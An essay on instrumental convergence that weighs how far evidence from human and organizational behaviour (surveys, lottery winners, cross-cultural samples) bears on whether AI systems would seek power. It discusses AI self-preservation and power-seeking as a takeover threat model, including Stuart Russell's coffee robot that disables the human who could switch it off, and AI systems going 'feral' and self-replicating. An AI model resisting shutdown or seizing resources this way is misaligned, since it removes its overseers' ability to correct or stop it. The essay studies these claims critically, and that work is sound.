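# Humans and human organizations as a test of instrumental convergence

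## The claim that different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals tend to share certain instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of artificial intelligence, gives the example of someone who donates to an organization for the poor. The donor's final goal is for people to be better off. Giving money is only an instrumental goal, so the donor would stop if they found out that it did nobody any good.

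Many instrumental goals are hardly useful for more than one purpose. A thirsty person fills a glass with water, for example, mainly because it is good for drinking. Money, however, is useful to a violinist, a missionary and an arms dealer alike. If enough means are like money, an observer could predict part of what an agent will do while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. The thesis took its present form in work on predicting what machines will do, but the idea is much older and was first about people.

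### Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in the conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print February 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of "drives". He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The drives he listed include improving themselves, protecting themselves, protecting their goals from change, and acquiring resources.

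In a talk on the paper, whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro worked through the argument for a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist. More space, time, matter and free energy would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone in the process. The same argument applies to almost any goal that takes resources. Omohundro compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

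The argument assumes an agent that pursues its goals consistently, and Omohundro thought that competition tends to produce such agents. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and end up no better off, and rivals will learn to exploit this. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes consistent agents in his analysis but doubts that the threat of exploitation is enough to show that capable agents must be consistent.

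The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

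Bostrom used the example of tax returns to show that a goal can be convergent without being a drive. Nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to file one, but filing is a fairly convergent goal in contemporary societies because it avoids trouble that would interfere with most other things a person wants. He also observed that people usually seek far more resources than their biological needs require, partly for comfort and in large part for social ends such as status, mates, friends and influence. Finally, he listed cases where other considerations outweigh a convergent value. For example, knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, so someone with access to reliable experts may sensibly do without it.

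Bostrom's list of five doesn't include power or status. Tarsney notes that power plays little explicit role in either founding text. Later writers made it the general category, reasoning that survival, resources, information and intelligence all add to what an agent can achieve. Power in this sense is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants. In ordinary speech the word often means influence over other people, but here it is broader. A farmer who digs a good well gains some power without ruling anyone. Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others.

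### Hobbes, Russell and Rawls

Thomas Hobbes made the argument about people in 1651, in the chapter of *Leviathan* titled *Of the Difference of Manners*. He denied that there is a single greatest good that every life aims at. He thought people seek a contented life in different ways because they have different passions and different opinions about what causes what. But he attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power ...".

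He attributes the pursuit of power less to greed than to insecurity. A person who would be content with moderate power may still need more, because he cannot protect his present means to live well without acquiring more. Kings, who have the greatest power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. Once it is secure, they want different things. Some seek fame from new conquests, others ease and sensual pleasure, and others admiration for their skill in some art.

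On this hypothesis, the search for power depends on insecurity, so one reason for accumulating more should weaken where people's possessions are safe. Later evidence can help test this. Hobbes also noticed that some people submit to power instead of seeking it. Those who love ease, and those who want knowledge and the arts of peace, are inclined to obey a common power because they want its protection, and so they use someone else's power as a means to their goals.

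Bertrand Russell's *Power* (1938) defines love of power, in its widest sense, as the desire to be able to produce intended effects on the outer world. Russell argued that anyone with a desire they cannot satisfy at once will also want the ability to satisfy it, and he insisted that this holds for the best desires as well as the worst. For example, someone who loves their neighbour will want the power to make the neighbour happy.

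Russell then distinguished two kinds of politician. One enters public life to get certain measures enacted. The other wants personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it. They may stand for the same office and campaign equally hard, but only the first is an example of instrumental convergence. Someone who wants power even where it brings no further benefit has an intrinsic preference for it, so power is one of that person's final goals. The charity example suggests that the two can be told apart, at least in principle, by removing what the power was supposed to achieve and seeing whether the person still wants it.

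Russell also wrote that love of power is almost universal in limited forms but rare in its absolute form. A woman who enjoys running her household may shrink from the powers of a prime minister, and people who know they are incompetent at something would rather follow a leader in it. Russell expected that where high office is open to everyone, the people who reach it will be fonder of power than average. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from which agents survive or attract notice rather than from what agents in general choose. Because of it, anyone who judges human ambition by the people in history books will overestimate how ambitious most people are.

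The precedent closest in form to Bostrom's thesis comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they knew neither their place in it nor their own values. To give them a basis for choosing, Rawls introduced "primary goods". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes these as goods that any rational person should want, whatever their plan of life: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. The people in the thought experiment assume that they would normally prefer more of these goods to less.

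Bostrom applied nearly the same reasoning to machines. Rawls's people do not know their own final goals and Bostrom's observer does not know the machine's, but this ignorance matters less than one would expect because the same means serve so many ends. Tarsney turns the idea into a definition. A means is convergent if a rational agent is more likely than not to pursue it when the agent's final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favored over any other.

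But Rawls supports the thesis less than this likeness suggests. By "powers" he meant mainly the legal and institutional prerogatives of an office, which is narrower than the ability to bring about outcomes. More importantly, he stipulated what people in a thought experiment would want, and he allowed that some real people might not want more of these goods, for religious or other reasons. Hobbes and Russell meant to describe real people, but they relied on reflection and historical examples and did not count cases.

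### Three claims in one sentence

Bostrom's sentence uses the word "implying" to move from a claim about what would help an agent to a claim about what agents will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks anyone who argues that power-seeking machines threaten humanity must establish.

| Claim | Thorstad's name for it | Content |
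|---|---|---|
| Usefulness claim | Goal Realization | Certain means would help to achieve a wide range of final goals |
| Pursuit claim | Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents will in fact pursue those means |
| Catastrophic pursuit claim | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents will pursue those means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity |

The usefulness claim requires only that, for most goals, an agent is more likely to succeed with the means in question than without it. We can often establish this without observing anyone's choices, and hardly anyone would dispute it for money. For power, it is close to true by definition, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith remarks in a passage that Tarsney quotes. But we can learn little about how agents behave from a claim that is true by definition.

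The pursuit claim also depends on everything else the agent cares about. If *v* is the value the agent places on the goal, and *c* is how much getting the means would set back the agent's other concerns, then a rational agent pursues the means only when (*p* − *q*) × *v* is greater than *c*. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, and he very much hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Money is equally useful to him in both cases, but *c* is higher for the robbery. Evidence for the pursuit claim therefore has to come from what agents do when getting the means conflicts with other things they want.

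Even then, to support the thesis as Bostrom stated it, a study has to show that people seek the means *because* it serves their other goals, not just that they seek it. People might seek money or rank because evolution gave them a taste for it, or because their neighbours do. The pursuit claim would then be true of them, but for reasons that have little to do with usefulness.

The catastrophic pursuit claim requires the inequality to keep holding as the agent gets more and more, until humanity permanently loses control of its future, with all the harm along the way included in *c*. Either satiation (having enough of a means and seeking no more) or concern for whoever stands to lose would stop an agent earlier. Thorstad observes that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, that many fewer seek great power at significant expense to others, and that "precious few" seek permanent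 control over humanity. He does not think fear of failure fully explains this. In his view, most normal people find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

That seems right as a description, but Thorstad offers it as common knowledge and cites no data. Even if none of our acquaintances are trying to rule the world, we can't tell how much of their restraint comes from distaste and how much from the hopeless difficulty of trying. Bostrom argues that modest goals need not produce modest behaviour. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check that there really were 32. Each further check adds almost nothing to its confidence, but if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, then *c*, in the terms above, is zero, and any gain, however small, justifies going on. People are never in that position, since effort tires them and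 other people push back.

Tarsney takes a position between these two. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. Medical training and a seat in parliament, for instance, each give a person options that the other does not, and we can't say which gives more power without knowing what the person wants to do. He argues that the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and very few people have ever had such a chance.

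### Why people and organizations make a test

Believers and sceptics both cite human beings as evidence, usually in passing. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, some degree of instrumental convergence is visible among people, who want many different things but often converge on making money or going to college. Omohundro mentioned the $8 billion human self-improvement industry when he argued that it would be hopeless to try to keep machines from improving themselves. Thorstad uses human examples to argue the sceptical side. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their examples bear on different claims. Money and college are evidence, though rather casual, for a moderate form of the pursuit claim, which Thorstad grants when he mentions his salary. His examples of bank robbery and world domination are evidence against moving from that moderate form to the catastrophic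 pursuit claim.

The examples also differ in how widely they apply. Going to college helps with many goals in an economy where employers ask for degrees, but it would have been little help to a medieval shepherd. Bostrom's claim is about means that are useful in a wide range of *situations* as well as for a wide range of goals, so a means that is useful in only one kind of society is weak support for it.

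Humans and their organizations provide far more evidence than passing examples use. Billions of people want to raise children, make religious converts, prove theorems, get drunk or be left in peace. Organizations such as banks, monasteries and public health agencies have goals at least as varied, and they often state them in founding documents. Many also keep accounts, so an investigator can compare an organization's stated purpose with what it later acquired. Some of these records cover centuries, which is long enough to show whether an organization that already had plenty sought more.

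Humans and human organizations are numerous, but they are not independent cases. Bostrom warned that human minds form a small cluster among all possible minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, he noted, yet their brains were nearly identical in design. People also copy one another, and organizations consist of people. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a sample of related ones, is therefore much smaller than the number of people and organizations.

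## Designing the test: measures, rival explanations and the size of the sample

Almost everyone would accept a gift of money. This tells us little about instrumental convergence, because anyone who thinks that people inherit a taste for wealth, or copy it from their neighbours, would have expected the same. A useful test looks for behaviour that is likely if people want money, status or power for the sake of their other goals, and unlikely otherwise. It has five steps:

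1. Check that the agents' final goals really differ.
2. Where possible, go by what the agents do and not by what they say.
3. Ask whether they stop seeking the means once it has served the goal.
4. Ask whether their effort varies with the price of the means and the odds that it will help.
5. Compare the results with what rival explanations predict. The main rivals are evolved drives, shared culture and imitation, and selection effects.

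### Goals, behaviour and reasons to stop

If a banker, a priest and a novelist all try to become famous because each wants above all to be admired, they share one final goal, so their behaviour is no evidence that different goals lead to the same means. If we described every goal as a way of being happy, though, everyone would want the same thing, and we would have no different goals to test the thesis with. For this test, two people's goals differ if one of them could succeed completely while the other failed. A missionary and a violinist have different goals, because the missionary could convert a whole country while the violinist never got to perform in a concert hall.

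The investigator also has to learn about the goals without inferring them from the means. This is easier with organizations, since founders usually write down a purpose before the organization has any money to justify. With individuals, the best evidence is often what they choose when the means would not serve the goal. A doctor who says she wants to run her hospital to improve treatment should lose interest if she learns that the director has no say over treatment. If she still wants the job, either she had other goals too or, like the second of Bertrand Russell's politicians, she wanted success itself.

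People's own accounts help us identify their final goals, but they are a poor guide to how hard people will pursue money or power. Anyone can tick a box for a higher income without giving anything up, and someone who wants power may not want to admit it. Working longer hours, moving to another city for a promotion and turning a promotion down all require a sacrifice, so they better show how much a person values money or power relative to other things. But behaviour doesn't reveal reasons, so the best design asks people about their final goals and then observes what they do about the means. Researchers can't give thousands of people a billion dollars each to see who gives some back, so for very large sums we have to rely on hypothetical questions and give the answers less weight.

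Someone who wants money for a sailing boat has a reason to stop earning extra once she owns the boat. But stopping is only weak evidence that she wanted money as a means, because evolved appetites have a stopping point too. Hungry people, for example, eat until they are full. Carrying on is also weak evidence that someone wants money for its own sake, since his goal may have no natural end, such as feeding the poor, or he may need more in order to keep what he has, as Hobbes described. A more informative test is whether the stopping point changes with the goal. If people want money as a means, those with expensive projects should go on earning for longer than those with cheap ones, and people whose savings are safe should stop sooner than equally rich people whose savings are not.

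The fourth step uses the earlier condition for pursuing a means, that (*p* − *q*) × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* and *q* are the chances of reaching the goal with the means and without it. Suppose two people consider the same evening job. Each has a goal worth 100 units (*v*) and would have to give up 10 units of whatever they care about (*c*) to take the job. The first wants to open a restaurant, and the extra pay would raise her chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. That is worth 30 units, so she takes the job. The second wants to finish a novel, and the pay would raise his chance only from 0.50 to 0.55. That is worth 5 units, so he turns the job down.

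If both simply liked money, and liked it equally, both would take the job or both would refuse it. A rise in *c* would separate the two explanations much less well, because even a hungry animal gives up on food that takes too much effort to reach. The investigator should therefore look for changes in *p* − *q*, the difference that the means makes to a particular goal.

### Evolved drives as a rival explanation

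People may seek resources and rank because ancestors who did so left more descendants than those who did not. This explanation differs from instrumental convergence, in which people seek resources and rank because these help them achieve their own goals. An inherited taste for them would have spread only because they were useful for reproduction. Someone with that taste will want more money even if her goal is to prove a theorem and she already has a desk, a pencil and a salary.

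The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun rely on this explanation in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal, not the goal itself. In their view, we associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, often violent primates for whom intelligence was a route to social dominance and so to offspring. Machines have no such history, so they need not have the drive. If they are right, human ambition is not evidence about machines.

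Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest, but give no figures.

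The elephants suggest that intelligence alone does not make an animal seek dominance, but they also fit the usefulness claim fairly well, since the sex that gains more from dominance is the one that fights for it. Natural selection and individual calculation could both produce this pattern. Selection adapts a species to what has worked over many generations, whereas an agent that reasons about means and ends can change its approach within hours. To tell the two apart, we need to see what individuals do when the usefulness of a means changes within their own lifetimes, preferably in ways their ancestors never encountered.

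The article set off an argument on Facebook, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. He described the case as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability *e* of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − *e* when it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 when it presses it. The best policy is therefore to press the button for any *e* above zero, even if the robot has no survival instinct or desire for power.

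LeCun and Zador objected more to the setup than to the arithmetic. LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself after it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can switch it off then. He also thought that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to leave safeguards out of the objective, or to leave themselves no way of adding more. Zador objected that killing people invites retaliation. As an invented example, suppose that the human has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching the robot off, but that other people have a 1 in 100 chance of stopping a robot that attacks someone. Pressing the button then lowers the chance of coffee from 99.9% to 99%, so a robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will leave the human alone.

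In the inequality, a safeguard raises *c* and retaliation lowers *p*. Both are objections to the pursuit claim, but Stuart Russell had a narrower purpose. His example shows, as he intended, that dangerous behaviour does not require anyone to build in a wish for survival or domination.

Alex Turner, who has worked on mathematical definitions of power-seeking, reviewed the exchange on his website, TurnTrout. He noticed a logical error in the article's subtitle, since even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that agents without an evolutionary history will lack one. He thinks the two sides should have debated how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that an agent learns to seek it, given a particular environment and a range of possible objectives. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* similarly argues that the task limits which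 plans would work, but an agent's choice among them depends on how it generates and selects plans.

The same caution applies to people, who are not perfect planners. The coffee robot shows that an agent can seek survival without an evolved drive, but a person may well have both the drive and the calculation. A shopkeeper may save to put her children through school and also enjoy watching the balance grow. LeCun suspected that the instrumental part of such a mixture is much weaker, and asked why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate if it isn't. But an animal that lives alone may have little use for subordinates, in which case the usefulness claim would also predict that orangutans don't try to dominate.

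In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry extends the evolutionary explanation from people's particular drives to the *kind* of goals they have, which persist across situations and which they defend against interference. A chess program has a goal only within a game, and it never resists being switched off just before checkmate. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry calls it an unfortunate accident that we use the word "goal" for both. On this view, even clear evidence that people seek money to further their projects might not carry over to machines, because having lifelong projects is also a product of natural selection. Observations of people can't refute this. At most they can show what agents with lasting goals do, and we would have to study machines to find out whether they have such goals.

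But calling a trait "evolved" explains less than it seems to. In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their designers intend, had neglected human beings as evidence. In their view, evolution shaped a learning process that forms each person's values from experience, rather than writing those values in directly. For example, no gene refers to anyone's own family, yet most people come to love theirs. They argued that if we understood how this happens, we could apply it to other learning systems without repeating human evolution, much as engineers built aircraft without breeding birds. Some readers objected that people treat one another decently partly because they have similar amounts of power, so the mechanism might fail in something far more powerful. Turner and Pope were interested mainly in how people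 come to care about things, but their argument applies to ambition too.

Money is a good example because it is too recent for natural selection to have produced a taste for it, so each person must learn to want it. If people learn this by finding out what money does for their projects, the evolved-drives explanation is the same as the convergence explanation, but the two remain distinct if people learn it because money brings some older reward, such as rank.

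### Could natural selection act on machines too?

Zador and LeCun assume that machines are not subject to natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disputed this in 2023, using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, since developers keep and copy some systems and abandon others, and that competition will favour selfish and power-hungry ones. If he is right, human ambition would be some evidence of how machines will behave, even if it came entirely from evolved drives.

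In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders of many kinds of dog favoured meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. The result was the opposite of selfishness. They conclude that we need to know who controls reproduction, because blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, while breeders can produce whatever traits they want.

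Boudry and Friederich do not equate domestication with safety, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal machines. They also don't accept that market competition is blind in the relevant sense. Airlines compete for customers, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. But they agree with Hendrycks about what would probably happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision for many generations.

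Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), make much the same distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but they find the comparison with livestock less comforting. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), their main objection is that farmers select for things like milk and fur colour, which don't affect who controls whom, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, and human control depends on our having more of it. Boudry answers that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond that developers will be able to judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting.

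The chess example seems to me to have only one relevant weakness, which is that a chess computer cannot acquire anything outside the game. Its docility is therefore little evidence about systems that can.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that blind selection tends to produce creatures that seek resources and dominance. Machines shaped by such selection would seek power whether or not it served their other goals, so the human case would be relevant to them, but not because of instrumental convergence. Evidence that people act from evolved drives therefore weakens the convergence explanation of human behaviour, but it is not especially reassuring about machines.

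### Copying and survivorship

People also want things because those around them want them. If imitation explains the pursuit of money, how hard people seek it should depend on how hard their neighbours and colleagues do, whatever their own goals are. If convergence explains it, someone with an expensive project should seek money even among people who are indifferent to it. The two explanations overlap, because copying successful people is an easy way to find out what works. An apprentice who imitates a merchant's thrift may benefit from it without knowing why. A better test is whether people drop a copied habit after it stops being useful to them.

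Selection effects can be large. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 are highly ambitious, and that each of them has a 10% chance of reaching high office, while everyone else has a 0.5% chance. On these invented figures, about 10 ambitious people and 4 or 5 others reach high office. Someone who studied only office-holders would find that roughly 69% were highly ambitious, compared with 10% of the population. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the sample before anyone knows the outcome, for example by following everyone who entered a profession in a given year. The same applies to organizations and states, since those that failed to acquire resources may have closed or lost their independence before anyone studied them.

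### How much one finding is worth

We can put rough numbers on the difference between a weak test and a strong one. Suppose that we give even odds to two explanations of why people seek money, convergence and an evolved drive, and set the others aside. All the probabilities in this example are invented. A survey finds that most people seek money. The probability of this finding is 0.9 if convergence is true and 0.8 if the evolved drive is. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of convergence as

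0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The survey raised our confidence in convergence from 50% to about 53%. Suppose a different study finds that people cut back their efforts when a change makes money less useful for their particular goals. If this finding has probability 0.8 under convergence and 0.3 under an evolved drive, it raises our confidence from 50% to about 73%. We would need about eight independent findings like the survey's to get as far. The second study also puts convergence at greater risk. If people had not cut back, the probabilities would have been 0.2 and 0.7, and our confidence would have dropped from 50% to about 22%.

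The starting probability also matters. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions. Someone who agrees might start at 20%, and the second study would raise that only to 40%.

The calculation also assumes that only one of the two explanations can be true, when both can be. If most people have an evolved taste for money and also use it for their projects, we should ask how much of their effort depends on its usefulness. The size of the cutback would be better evidence of that than the fact that people cut back at all.

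### The effective sample size

Even a strong finding may rest on fewer cases than it seems to. If *n* measurements are independent and each has variance *s*², their average has variance *s*²/*n*. If every pair has the same correlation *r*, the variance of the average rises to *s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing *s*² by this variance gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

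One survey about how much money people would want was answered by 7,860 people. If shared ancestry and culture give their answers a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 7,860 / (1 + 7,859 × 0.05), or about 20. A sample of 100 people would already give about 17. As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/*r*, which is 20 here, so even surveying everyone on earth would not raise it above that.

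| Assumed correlation *r* | Effective sample size for 7,860 people | Upper limit, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 887 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 5 |

The answer depends heavily on *r*, and the value of 0.05 is an assumption. We have no good way to measure *r*, because that would require comparing humans with a sample of unrelated intelligent agents. The formula also assumes that all the measurements have the same variance and that every pair of people is equally correlated, although siblings resemble each other more than strangers do.

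The figure of 20 applies if we use people to estimate how capable agents in general behave. If we only want to know how people behave, what they all have in common is part of what we are measuring, and a well-chosen sample of 7,860 is large.

Comparing groups within the sample works even better. Suppose we want to know whether people with expensive projects seek more money than people with cheap ones. If their common inheritance raises everyone's interest in money by the same amount, it cancels out when we subtract one group's average from the other's. This is another reason to prefer the third and fourth steps of the test to a simple count of people who want money. But subtraction doesn't remove every shared influence. If a common culture has taught everyone that big projects call for a lot of money, that teaching can itself produce a difference between the groups.

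Adding countries raises the effective sample size more than adding people from the same country, provided that the countries are independent. If our 7,860 people came in equal numbers from 30 unrelated countries, and the correlation of 0.05 held only between compatriots, the effective sample size would be about 559. But countries inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from one another, so a custom found in 30 places may have only one origin. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, 2018) reports that Galton worried that customs from a common source are copies of one original. Darwin had seen the same danger in comparisons between species, which may share two traits merely because one ancestor happened to have both.

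The anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White selected the 186 cultures in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample to try to get independent observations. In *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?*, Eff (2001) tested the sample for resemblances between neighbours and between cultures with related languages. An investigator could run the same check on any list of societies that pursue wealth or rank. According to *Non-Independence of Nations*, few published cross-cultural studies try to control for links between societies, and no single remedy suits every case. Two countries may be alike because one copied the other, for instance, or because a third factor such as climate affects both.

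Societies that inherited a custom from a common ancestor can still provide separate evidence about why it persists, because each may keep it for its own reasons. There are therefore more independent cases for explaining why people still seek wealth than for explaining how they began to. For the question of origins, it is safer to count changes than societies. Forty societies that hoard silver because a common ancestor did count as one case, while four unrelated peoples who each took up hoarding soon after they began to trade count as four.

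## Money: who seeks it and when they stop

Money is the clearest example of something useful for almost any goal, and people who haven't decided what they want can keep it until they do. Nearly everyone in a market society seeks some, while a few foraging peoples accumulate hardly anything. It is less clear how much money people seek and what makes them stop.

### How much people say they want

Introductory economics textbooks commonly teach that people have unlimited wants. *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) tested this by surveying 7,860 people in 33 countries on six continents. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and then chose a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold at each step up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest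 person in the world at the time.

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains why Bain and Bongiorno used a lottery. People who imagine getting rich may also imagine what it would take, and the thought of long hours, risky investments or crime could put them off large sums they would otherwise want. The researchers therefore told everyone that the odds were the same for every prize.

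This makes *c*, what people give up to get the money, close to zero in the inequality (*p* − *q*) × *v* > *c*. Their imagined position is like that of Bostrom's paperclip maker when checking its work used up nothing it cared about. Anyone with any use for another dollar should have chosen $100 billion.

In every country, most people chose less than the maximum. The share who chose the maximum ranged from 8% to 39% and was under a quarter overall. In 86% of countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. A million dollars would give a 38-year-old who lives to 78 only $25,000 a year, according to the news site Quartz.

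The people who chose the maximum tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education and socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference. The maximum was no more popular in rich countries than in poor ones, but it was more popular where people accept inequality more readily and put more weight on the group. Almost 40% of Indonesians chose it, compared with fewer than 20% of Britons. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) mentions China as an exception, because it ranks high on both measures but few people there wanted the maximum.

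These differences between countries have more than one possible explanation. A fortune is more useful where people defer to the rich, because it buys more. But people may also learn from those around them how much it is normal to want, and 33 countries with overlapping histories are too few to separate the two explanations.

Bain and Bongiorno did not specify a purpose for the prize, but they asked people to name the most important change they would make if they won it. Those who chose the maximum were more likely to say they would help others. We would expect this if people want money as a means, because helping others has no natural end. But these people ranked helping others no higher among their values than the other participants did. Some of them may have picked the largest number first and thought of a use for it afterwards.

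It is odd that so many people turned down free money. Someone who needs only $10 million could take the $100 billion and give the rest to a cause they believe in. Perhaps this didn't occur to them, since a question about your ideal life draws attention to your own life. Or perhaps great wealth looks like a burden. *Do people believe that you can have too much money?* (Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel) reports five studies in which a total of 1,504 people imagined larger and larger lottery wins. On average, the happiness they expected rose until the win reached about £10 million and then fell. For many people, then, *c* is not zero even when the money is free, so they have a reason to stop although more money would still help with some of their goals.

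### Whether wants grow with income

People have nothing at stake when they answer surveys like these, and few of us can picture the difference between $10 million and $10 billion. People may also be wrong about where they would stop. In *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* (2026), Berggren models people whose pursuit of higher standards raises the benchmark by which they judge what they get, so each improvement satisfies them only briefly. The model is about the refinement of wants rather than the size of fortunes, but the same thing could happen with money. Someone who would choose $10 million today might set a new target on reaching it.

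Bain writes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that several economists made a similar objection to Bain and Bongiorno's survey. They cited the economist Richard Easterlin's work on American surveys from 1975 to 1991, which listed ten goods, including a vacation home, a second car and travel, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes. However much people earned, on average they wanted about two more of the goods than they already had.

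Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same surveys. They objected that Easterlin and his colleagues had analysed selected groups, such as people of a certain age in a certain year, and had sometimes used education as a stand-in for income. When they included all 11,865 respondents and used reported incomes, people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. About a third of the respondents had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

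Reviewers objected that a list of ten goods leaves out most of what people might want. Bain answers that nobody held this against Easterlin, who used the same list. That is fair, but the objection is still a good one, because a person who has all ten goods may want a yacht. The question about wanting a lot of money is better evidence, since money can buy things that are not on the list. But comparing richer people with poorer people doesn't show how one person's wants change as they get richer.

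Bain also quotes a journal editor, an economics professor, who wrote that "the number of economists seriously believing in literal non-satiation is very, very small". If the editor is right, the textbooks overstate what economists think. We have only Bain's side of these exchanges, though, and he was trying to get the paper published.

All of Bain and Bongiorno's results are compatible with instrumental convergence, because the thesis doesn't require people's wants to be insatiable. One result weakly supports Hobbes's view that people seek more to protect what they have. The share of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, when, according to Bain, the government provided fewer public services and people had to rely more on themselves. But many other things changed in America over those years.

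### What lottery winners do

Lottery winners are better evidence than surveys because chance decides who gets richer, and we can then see how hard those people work for more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow 90,731 Americans of working age who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. People who play lotteries may differ from people who don't, so the study compared each year's winners with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings moved in parallel until the first group won. The first group's earnings then fell by about 10% within a year and stayed down.

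A prize arrives all at once, but a person can live on it for decades. Golosov and colleagues therefore calculated how much yearly income each prize would provide if the winner spread it evenly over the years until age 80. Winners' later income from savings suggests that they did something close to this. For each extra dollar of such income, households earned about 50 cents less and so paid about 10 cents less in tax. The amount left for spending was

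1.00 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60.

Households spent about 60 cents of each dollar and gave up the other 40 cents in take-home pay, mostly by working less. Winners also became more likely to move to lower-paying employers and less likely to move to higher-paying ones, presumably because they now cared more about other aspects of the job.

The Swedish records allow an even cleaner comparison. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 working-age players in three lotteries. They grouped the players so that, within each group, only chance determined how much each person won. In one lottery, for example, they compared each big winner with people of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5%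 of average earnings. The reduction lasted more than ten years, and most of it came from shorter hours.

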